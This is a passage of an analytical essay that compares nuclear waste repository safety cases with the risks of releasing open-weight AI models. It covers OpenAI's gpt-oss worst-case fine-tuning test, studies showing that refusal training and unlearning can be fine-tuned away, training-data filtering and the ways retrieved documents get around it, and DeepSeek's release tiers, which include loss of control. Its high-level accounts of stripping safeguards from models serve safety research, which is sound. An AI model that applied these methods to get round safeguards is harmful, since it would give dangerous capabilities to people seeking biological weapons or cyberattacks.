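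The assumed rate tripled in 27 years, and the DOE expects it to keep rising for many years because each new year adds many wells to the 100-year window, while the year that drops out had very few. In the year to August 2023, companies completed 1,174 deep wells in the basin. At that pace, they would drill about 508 holes per square kilometre over 10,000 years and hit the waste about 60 times, but the oil would run out long before then. The historical average is therefore too low for the present and probably much too high for the distant future. It is a convention that the operator and regulator can both check, but it has little value as a forecast.

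Regulators once expected less drilling. In non-binding guidance from 1985 (*Appendix C to Part 191* of the Code of Federal Regulations), the EPA judged that an operator need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years near sedimentary rock, or more than 3 elsewhere. The drilling rate in the Delaware Basin had passed 30 by the first application and was nearly five times that figure by 2023.

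The lower figure, 3 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, shows how much the choice of site matters. Onkalo's 3,300 canister holes, each 1.75 metres wide, have a combined area of about 0.008 square kilometres. At that drilling rate, the expected number of hits is 0.024, or about a one in 40 chance of a hit.

WIPP has nevertheless kept its certificate. When EPA (2025) approved two more areas for waste, it found that average releases would still be below its limits. They stay below the limits because each borehole releases so little. Van Luik and colleagues also discuss a method engineers first proposed in 1982 for reducing the number of boreholes. Companies would drill at an angle from a safe distance and remove the oil and gas from under the repository, leaving later prospectors less to find.

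### The deliberate intruder

All these calculations leave out people who break in on purpose. If a crew realises that it has hit radioactive waste and carries on, SKB treats everything it does from then on as deliberate and excludes it from the assessment. Specialists give several reasons for leaving out deliberate intrusion, some stronger than others.

ICRP's *Radiation Protection Recommendations as Applied to the Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* treats the consequences for a deliberate intruder as primarily that person's own responsibility. This is reasonable for a treasure hunter who ignores the warnings and receives a dose, but it does not protect the neighbours, and the same passage acknowledges that intrusion may affect other people. Similarly, blaming whoever strips the safeguards from an AI model for what follows may settle who is guilty but does not protect the victims.

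Another reason is that people who know what they are digging up will take care. A catalogue of repository events from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency partly supports this, on the grounds that greater knowledge and better technology make environmental harm less likely. But it also treats deliberate intrusion as relevant to safety, and rates unauthorised intrusion as more likely to do harm than authorised intrusion. The argument therefore holds for a future government that retrieves its canisters with proper equipment, but not for thieves.

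Unpredictability is a poor reason to leave deliberate intrusion out of a safety assessment. SKB cannot estimate how likely a future society is to drill a well at a repository, but it still calculates the dose using a stylised scenario. Nobody can estimate how likely a future society is to raid a repository either, which is a reason to use a stylised scenario for deliberate intrusion too.

The EPA gave a more practical reason in its 1985 guidance. It wanted operators to concentrate on intrusions that siting, design or warning markers could usefully prevent or reduce, and it accepted that no reasonable precaution could deal with some of the worst cases. Any country able to mine copper could also mine a repository. Depth makes this slower and more expensive, but no operator could get a licence if the rules required making it impossible.

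### The plutonium mine

Repositories also face adversaries, because spent fuel contains plutonium, which a government or an armed group might want for weapons. About 1 percent of spent fuel is plutonium, so each of Onkalo's canisters, which will hold about two tonnes of fuel, will contain nearly 20 kilograms of it. That is more than twice the 8-kilogram threshold the IAEA's inspectors use, which is roughly the amount from which someone could make a first nuclear bomb.

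Radioactive decay makes the waste safer for people living nearby but also easier to steal. In the first centuries, penetrating radiation from caesium-137 would quickly kill anyone who handled the fuel without heavy shielding. After 300 years the caesium is nearly gone, but 99 percent of the plutonium-239 remains. The plutonium also slowly becomes more suitable for weapons, because plutonium-240, an isotope that makes bombs harder to design, decays nearly four times as fast as plutonium-239. For these reasons, critics have called repositories plutonium mines.

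Defenders of burial reply that a thief would have to dig down hundreds of metres and then separate the plutonium from the fuel in a chemical plant. A country able to do both could more easily use fuel still in surface storage, or build a small reactor. Extracting the plutonium before burial would avoid leaving it to be mined later, but would put material that is much closer to a weapon into circulation today. The defenders have the better case for the coming century, since the practical alternative to burial is surface storage. Their case is weaker after that, when the fuel is easier to handle and there may be no one monitoring the site.

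The IAEA monitors spent fuel repositories through nuclear safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection it uses to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors verify the fuel before the operator buries it. Safeguards continue after closure because the IAEA does not regard buried spent fuel as beyond recovery. Inspectors can use satellite images, seismic sensors and site visits to look for new tunnels, which take months or years to dig and are difficult to hide.

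Safeguards against plutonium theft conflict with the rule that a closed repository may not depend on anyone's care. The safety case can ignore theft because another institution is responsible for preventing it, but that institution has to last as long as the plutonium is worth stealing, which is far longer than the few centuries for which an operator may count on records and markers. Preventing theft can also conflict with preventing accidental drilling, since a thief could use the same markers and archives that warn drillers away.

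WIPP offers a partial alternative. It already holds some surplus plutonium that the DOE has blended with other material, and the department plans to dispose of much more the same way, according to the EPA. Blending makes the plutonium harder to recover, even if inspectors never return, but it doesn't prevent recovery.

Developers of open-weight models have no equivalent of the inspectors. Excavating a repository is slow and conspicuous, but researchers nearly doubled an Alibaba model's score in a mathematics contest with less than half an hour of computing. People can fine-tune a downloaded model on rented or private machines that no agency inspects. If a developer leaves deliberate misuse out of its safety case, no one else is responsible for addressing it.

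### What the drilling calculations take for granted

The drilling calculations assume that intruders do not know what they have hit. This limits the damage, because drillers have good reason to stop once they find out, and the EPA's guidance lets operators assume that drillers will soon notice. Someone who downloads a model's weights knows what they are and usually has the developer's documentation, and a person looking for a dangerous ability will carry on after finding it.

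Some people damage a model's safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a small company that adapts a model for customer service may release a less safe version. A developer could borrow SKB's approach by assuming a typical user with typical data and measuring the result, though this would not cover hostile users.

The calculations also assume that each intrusion breaches only a small part of the repository. Most wells recently drilled near WIPP are about 31 centimetres wide at the depth of the waste. Seventeen such holes would cut away about 1.3 square metres of a 118,000-square-metre target, or one part in 90,000. Erosion, gas and brine would bring up more, but most of the waste would stay where it was. SKB likewise expects a borehole to damage the barriers only locally. A breach of a released model is not limited in this way, because each download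 is the complete model, and someone who removes the safeguards from a copy can use all of its abilities.

Finally, the formula for N adds up hits as separate accidents, so one intrusion must not make the next one easier. For repositories, the first hole does not lead anyone to drill the second, and a crew that brought up radioactive waste would probably discourage others from drilling there.

With published weights, the first success makes all the later ones easy. The person who manages it can upload the modified model or the recipe, and everyone else can skip the work. If m people try to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, and each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

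1 − (1 − p)^m

If 500 people each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3 percent. The expected number of successes is five, close to the number of hits in WIPP's first application. At WIPP that means about five small leaks spread over 10,000 years. With a model, someone almost certainly produces the dangerous version, and after one upload the other 495 people have it too.

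A developer therefore gains little from estimating how often people will try. The Yucca Mountain rule is a better precedent because it requires the DOE to assume a breach and work out how bad it would be. A worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer attacks its own model before release, starts from the same assumption. However, the developer has to imagine a skilled attacker who knows exactly what to look for, rather than the ordinary crew drilling for water in the Yucca Mountain scenario.

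## OpenAI's gpt-oss test: people who modify a model on purpose

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, a team at the company trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Google and Meta had reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, but a refusal rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave once someone has trained the refusals away.

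The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a crucial step for open-weight releases. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### The attack OpenAI rehearsed

Wallace and colleagues imagine an adversary who understands machine learning, has good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and can collect specialist data, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

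The adversary's budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that would cost 4.2 million dollars, a seven-figure sum like the adversary's budget. This figure leaves out staff, research and failed experiments, so the adversary mainly lacks know-how.

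The test covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up AI research, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and a little extra training was unlikely to get it there.

The team first produced a version that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept all of its general ability. They then trained the model further on biology or hacking tasks, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They let it use a web browser and, for hacking tasks, also a command line.

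OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" when it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model it had already judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For the main biology tests, it also had scores from experts with doctorates.

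### The scores, and how they have aged

The table combines results from the paper, which are for a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, with results from the model card, which are for the released version.

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, within about a point of o3 |
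| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the expert and o3 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | None completed without hints, the same as o3 |

The gains in biology were substantial, and most came from removing the model's refusals and from web browsing. The released model had scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any.

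The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped it progress only 4 percent of the time. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

The team also estimated what persistence could achieve. The usual formula for at least one success assumes independent attempts, but a model that has failed a puzzle tends to fail again in the same way. For k attempts that each succeed with probability p, Wallace and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

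chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

in which a smaller α means that each retry adds less. Suppose p is 10 percent. With independent attempts (α = 1), 14 are enough to pass a 75 percent chance of success, but with α = 0.5 it takes about 173. For the professional hacking puzzles, the fit gave 367 attempts. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could afford that many, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before the last one.

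OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach High in either area. It was slightly ahead of the open-weight models in biology. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, which reduced the marginal risk OpenAI could attribute to its own release.

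In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was "limited".

These scores are now out of date. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests and scored at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, set records for searching and browsing the web.

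Those tests are general and don't measure weapons knowledge, but browsing was one of the two main sources of gpt-oss's gains in biology. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its hosted model ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held, open-weight models reached ChatGPT Agent's general level in the first half of 2026.

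### The same question as at Yucca Mountain

OpenAI's test follows the same logic as the drilling rule for Yucca Mountain. OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals and train it to do harm, then measured what the modified model could do. OpenAI therefore did not have to estimate how many people would try.

Both scenarios also rely on present-day methods, but OpenAI's is harsher because its adversary has the company's best training techniques and expert-assembled data that a novice would struggle to match.

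The American government wrote the drilling scenario that the DOE had to use, and the ICRP's benchmarks for intrusion doses are public. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own scenario, ran the test, and compared the result with a threshold it has not published.

### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method. SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, submitted 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22. METR's own account, METR (2025), is more useful than these totals.

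OpenAI considered only reviewers' suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between a draft of the paper and the published version.

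METR's main unresolved complaint is that OpenAI did not give clear criteria for calling a model High. When METR asked for them, OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them.

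In OpenAI's measurements, o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. It fell short only on the test about published lab protocols, so the claim that o3 was below High, and that gpt-oss was therefore safer still, depended heavily on that one result. Outsiders who don't know how many tests a model must pass to be rated High cannot check that gpt-oss failed enough of them.

One recommendation was to drop the protocol test because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, since removing it would have left a large gap, and added the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers a model cannot have seen online. Both o3 and gpt-oss fell short of the experts there too. The added test is a good response to the worry about relying on a single test, but it helps less with another problem. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the questions are harmless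 stand-ins, and that nobody knows exactly how skill at repairing an ordinary protocol translates into skill at making a weapon.

Reviewers also wanted OpenAI to use better scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work, in every test. OpenAI did this for some of the hacking tests but declined to extend it to the rest because it expected little benefit. None of the extra methods it tried for hacking raised scores by more than four points, and taking a majority vote among repeated answers did not help in biology. But Wallace and colleagues concede that other researchers have had better results with more elaborate scaffolding, and that their own training data were small and had gaps. For instance, the hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

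OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm with other open-weight models as released. The others would probably have scored higher after the same fine-tuning, which would have made the risk added by gpt-oss look smaller. A fairer comparison would not lower the total risk, however. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach High without any single one standing out.

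METR's most important point about the budget is in a footnote. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and someone else, possibly with no money, might then use that version to do harm. OpenAI's threat model excludes this case.

Zhang argues more broadly that developers often leave their imagined adversary vague. He says they should specify its technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. The gpt-oss paper does better than most on skill and money, but its threat model sets no time limit, and anyone with a permanent copy of the weights has plenty of time.

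### How a modifier differs from a driller

A drilling crew near WIPP hits whatever happens to lie under its rig. Someone modifying a model can try many methods and keep the one that works best. If method i brings the model to a score of c_i, the modifier ends up with

max(c_1, c_2, …, c_n)

where n is the number of methods available. A developer who tries only some of these methods gets the maximum of a smaller set, which can equal the true maximum but never exceed it. If there are 20 methods, and the developer tests 5 without knowing which is best, the chance of including the best one is 5/20, or 25 percent. A developer with good judgement will do better than chance, but the error always runs in the same direction.

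In practice n is very large, because a single fine-tuning run involves many choices, including the data, the length of training and the algorithm. Six choices with five options each give 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, and Casper and colleagues think exhaustive testing would take too much computation. OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning. Researchers know less about how other changes, such as merging a model with another one or compressing it, affect safety.

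The number of methods for modifying a model also grows after release. A repository agency that assumes present-day drills is probably not far wrong about the size of a borehole. Training methods are more likely to change, and a developer that assumes present-day ones leaves those changes out. OpenAI used o3 to write some of its biology exercises, and people who modify the model later will have stronger models to help them. As computing gets cheaper, many more people will also be able to afford the kind of modification in OpenAI's scenario.

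Past tests of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning give another reason to distrust a developer's own test. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best safeguards hold for only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one step may use many examples, but developers do seem to attack their own work less effectively than outsiders do.

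OpenAI had an advantage over most such inventors, because few groups could train a reasoning model better in August 2025. Its result was therefore probably a fair estimate of what most adversaries could have achieved that month. The model card states more cautiously that the hacking scores are likely to be lower bounds, because better scaffolding or training could raise them substantially.

### Modified copies in circulation

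Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also cite research that found versions trained for malicious tasks. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

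The count of text models is weaker evidence. Novelists, security researchers and criminals may all use a model that no longer refuses, and nobody knows in what proportions. One of the "uncensored" models that Wallace and colleagues mention is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the search company Perplexity published openly after removing its political censorship. The number of such files shows that removing refusals is routine, but not how much damage has followed. Removing refusals also gives a model no new knowledge, whereas OpenAI's test tried to add dangerous skill as well.

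A terrorist can download a relevant modified version that a better-funded developer, such as METR's hypothetical start-up, has published. A scenario for released weights should therefore assume the budget of the best-funded person or group likely to publish such a version, whatever their intentions, rather than the terrorist's own budget.

OpenAI kept its maliciously trained weights private and described its method only in outline. A worst-case test creates the model it is meant to assess, so the developer has to guard that model as carefully as hazardous material.

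### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Consequence analysis carries over from repositories to released weights. Assuming a breach is even more reasonable for a model, because a breach is nearly certain. However, a good result means something different for a model than for a repository.

Strömberg and colleagues discuss a repository in which every canister has failed on the day of closure. The resulting dose is close to a true worst case for a slow leak, because no canister can release more than was put into it. OpenAI did the equivalent for refusals by removing them completely, but it could not do the same for ability, because nobody has a list of what a model might learn to do. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but cannot show that it is safe. The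 same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

A developer could assume that modifiers will eventually raise the model to the level of the best hosted system of the day, and ask whether the release would still be acceptable. Repository engineers make a similarly pessimistic assumption about a barrier they cannot vouch for. For gpt-oss, the obvious stand-in for the best hosted system was ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High in biology. Under this assumption, OpenAI could not have relied on gpt-oss's measured scores and would have needed another argument for release. The assumption may also be far too pessimistic for a model of fixed size, and a developer that applied it strictly might never release anything capable.

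A less drastic approach is to add a safety margin to the test score, based on retests of older models. The margin could be set so that, for example, only one older model in twenty exceeded it. This gives an estimate with a stated chance of being wrong, and it works only if the new model resembles the old ones. The retests also require models that already have genuine worst-case test results, and gpt-oss could be one of the first.

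gpt-oss would probably gain less after release than the Alibaba model did in the mathematics contest, because OpenAI had already trained it heavily on reasoning. But nobody yet knows whether a sensible margin for the biology tests is 2 points or 20. Someone other than the developer should set the margin and publish it before the test, along with the pass mark and the adversary's budget.

A repository operator can also make the worst case less severe by putting less waste in each canister. The nearest equivalent for a model developer is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that someone who modifies the model has less to recover.

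## Filtered training data: a barrier built into the weights

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest openly documented test of leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. The second group's resulting lack of knowledge is the closest thing a published model has to an engineered barrier, because it is part of the weights and is copied with them.

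### Taking the biology out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their pretraining documents by computer, in two stages, because there were far too many for people to read. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 91 percent of the documents passed this check and stayed in the collection. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, could then check the flagged documents and restore harmless ones, such as a news report that mentions pathogens. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

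In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8 percent of the main collection. A milder version used the classifier in the last part of training, which reduced the share of documents discarded there from 9 to 5 percent. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about one-seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

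The team used multiple-choice questions to test the models on harmless biology that is closely related to weapons work. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the published test, compared with 25 percent for guessing blindly among the four options. Even after the team dropped the questions that other models could guess, the filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

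### How long the filter holds

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, over about 10,000 updates to the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that dangerous topics produce scrambled internal signals.

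When the models were fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models learned no dangerous biology. A company that adapts a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

Someone deliberately trying to undo the filtering could do so more easily than 10,000 steps might suggest. The fine-tuning used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars in computing and treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance.

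O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much fine-tuning, but they expect the main obstacle to be getting the training material. The public biology dataset and its test questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and genuinely dangerous text would be harder to assemble. That is plausible, but once someone publishes a model with the filtered knowledge restored, others can use it without assembling the data themselves.

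### Why later safeguards come off so easily

Pretraining gives a model its knowledge, and most safeguards added afterwards change only what the model does with it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself, but they mostly seem to suppress it, since a little further training brings it back far faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

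In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection against tampering. For every model, they found at least one modification that made it comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability.

Many protective methods try to slow further training, and there is also a mathematical reason for pessimism about them. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that for a broad class of these methods, an attacker who knows enough can restore the normal speed with an overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They still see a use for such methods against accidental misuse. Filtering does not obviously belong to this class, because it leaves knowledge out instead of slowing the training that would restore it.

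### Supplying the missing page

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 biology questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine or a folder of papers can therefore get around part of the filter without changing the weights. Unfiltered models have a similar weakness. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), models gave harmful answers most often when one of the documents they retrieved contained the harmful information.

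Circuit breaking did help here, because it stopped models from using the dangerous text in their prompts. The table compares circuit breaking with filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

| What the user does | Filter alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| Fine-tunes on harmless text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Fine-tunes on the missing biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
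| Supplies a document with the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tunes and supplies a document | Fails | Fails |

Models with both defences did better against several kinds of attack, but they also failed against the combination in the last row.

It is unclear how much the open-book result matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a novice who needs to find and combine fifty papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than novices. If the same is true of models, a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would be at a disadvantage even with good sources, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

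### The follow-ups of 2026

In most later work on language models, filtering removes more of the targeted capability as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one 30th. Filtering words and phrases also slightly weakened the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

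Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters when they held back papers on subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Their larger filtered models also resisted fine-tuning better. However, they gave the attacker the same half-million tokens at every model size, which is a smaller share of the original training for larger models.

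They also found that filtering depends heavily on good labels. When half the documents had no label, the filter let the unlabelled ones through, and the model performed as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training. Their alternative steers what the model learns about each subject into a separate module, which the developer can delete before publishing. This lowered the figure to 60 percent.

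In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and added a second step. At regular intervals during pretraining, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting them. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. Even the larger amount was only about one ten-thousandth of the original training. However, predicting medical text is a fairly loose test of medical knowledge, and on medical questions the treated model stayed behind the filtered-only model throughout the attack.

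Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work with protein sequences instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral tasks and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for under 80 dollars, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. The cost of fine-tuning rises with model size, but most of the missing data is public, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues count on is largely absent. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard.

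None of these follow-ups used a model larger than the original, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The evidence for bigger models is thin and rather discouraging. Casper and colleagues report that a filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders cannot tell whether this one was poorly designed or whether large models learn too much from the material a filter misses. Casper called his own team's filter a proof of concept in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, and that description still seems right.

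### What a developer can claim credit for

A repository safety case includes a barrier in the dose calculation when the evidence justifies relying on it. Operators cannot rely on guards in the long run. Similarly, a developer cannot rely on its hosted safeguards after release, because they are not released with the weights. A developer that tests its model with these safeguards switched on learns little about the weights it will publish.

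The remaining safeguards are those in the weights. Refusal training and unlearning resemble burying waste deeper, since the dangerous knowledge is still in the model but takes more work to extract. Filtering the training data is more like changing the waste itself, because it leaves less dangerous knowledge to extract.

If an operator removes plutonium from spent fuel, somebody has to store the plutonium. A developer who leaves papers out of a training set creates no such by-product, because the papers stay in libraries. Their availability also makes the filtering reversible. Anyone who has the papers can train the model on them, whereas a canister buried without plutonium will never acquire any from its surroundings.

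### Different processes, known rates, separate failures

A repository's copper, clay and rock barriers work through different processes, as the IAEA standard requires, and so do a model's safeguards, to some extent. Filtering keeps knowledge out of the model, while circuit breaking interferes with the use of knowledge, which is why each held against an attack that defeated the other. But both exist only in the same set of weights, and fine-tuning can change all of those weights. It can therefore breach both safeguards, just as a single borehole can pass through every barrier in a repository.

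Engineers can also measure how fast copper corrodes. The nearest equivalent for a filter is a curve of test scores against fine-tuning steps, and O'Brien and colleagues published several. These curves are useful, but the rate depends on the attacker's choices, whereas corrosion by sulphide involves no attacker. O'Brien and colleagues accept that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

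A filtered model can gain some of the missing ability without any forbidden data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on permitted, non-viral experiments, it closed 63 percent of its gap to the original unfiltered model in one viral test and 33 percent in another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained. Posiva can calculate in advance how much radium will build up in its fuel, but nobody can yet calculate how much ability a filtered model will gain this way.

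Independence matters most, because it lets an engineer multiply. If three barriers each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that there is also a chance c of a single event that defeats all of them. With p1, p2 and p3 as the separate chances of failure, the chance of losing everything becomes

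c + (1 − c) × p1 × p2 × p3

If c, the chance that a single cause defeats every barrier, is 2 percent, the chance that all the barriers fail is 2.1 percent. That is about twenty times higher than if they failed independently, and strengthening any one barrier hardly reduces it. Repositories have some shared causes of failure too, since eroded clay lets sulphide reach the copper faster. For published weights, c is close to one whenever the attacker is good at fine-tuning and has the right data.

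Against such an attacker, it makes more sense to add up costs than to multiply probabilities. Someone with a private copy can remove one safeguard, check the result, save it and start on the next. If removing safeguard i costs C_i, the total is at most

C = C_1 + C_2 + … + C_n

If three safeguards each cost 100 dollars to remove, removing all three costs 300 dollars, or less if one cheap method removes two of them at once.

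Developers could still borrow a test from repositories, which is to assume that a barrier has failed completely and work out the consequences, as in the Swedish calculation with every canister broken. For a filtered model, this means testing an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The filter is an extra layer of protection only if the unfiltered model would be safe enough to publish. Otherwise, the safety case depends on the filter alone. Training a large model twice is very expensive, but the deletable modules that Roland and colleagues designed would give a developer both versions from one training run.

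### Specialist biology and general coding

The repository method of relying on several barriers carries over in a weaker form, and it works best for specialised knowledge. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, gives a plausible reason. Much of biology rests on particular findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns these more from specific documents than by inference. The company also concedes that a capable enough model might work out some of what a filter removed.

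For dangerous biology, a developer could reasonably count a well-tested filter as a strong barrier against accidental changes to the model and as a delay for novices who lack the data or skill to teach it the missing material. The developer should expect the filter to give almost no protection against a well-equipped laboratory. Filtering also makes the model less helpful to virologists and vaccine researchers.

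Filtering is much less effective against behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from training data did not consistently make models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that filtering very narrow scientific topics has also had disappointing results, so a developer may have to remove a whole field for the effect to last.

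Filtering probably works worst for hacking. A model that can write and debug software already has much of what it needs to find security flaws, and a developer who filtered all of that out would no longer have a coding model. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence. Roland and colleagues successfully filtered out cybersecurity papers, but they measured how well their models predicted such papers, not whether the models could break into a network. Ordinary faults, such as mishandling tools, held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests, and developers are working hard to fix these faults for everyone's benefit.

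## DeepSeek's release tiers: risk measured against models already available

Even a well-filtered model keeps some dangerous abilities, so its developer has to decide how much danger is too much. For repositories, regulators set a numerical limit, such as Finland's 0.1 millisieverts a year. AI developers have no agreed limit, and they often compare a new model with the models people can already download. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for making that comparison.

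### Three tiers and two reference groups

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, as 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area. A model that trails the frontier on average can still lead in one area, such as hacking, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

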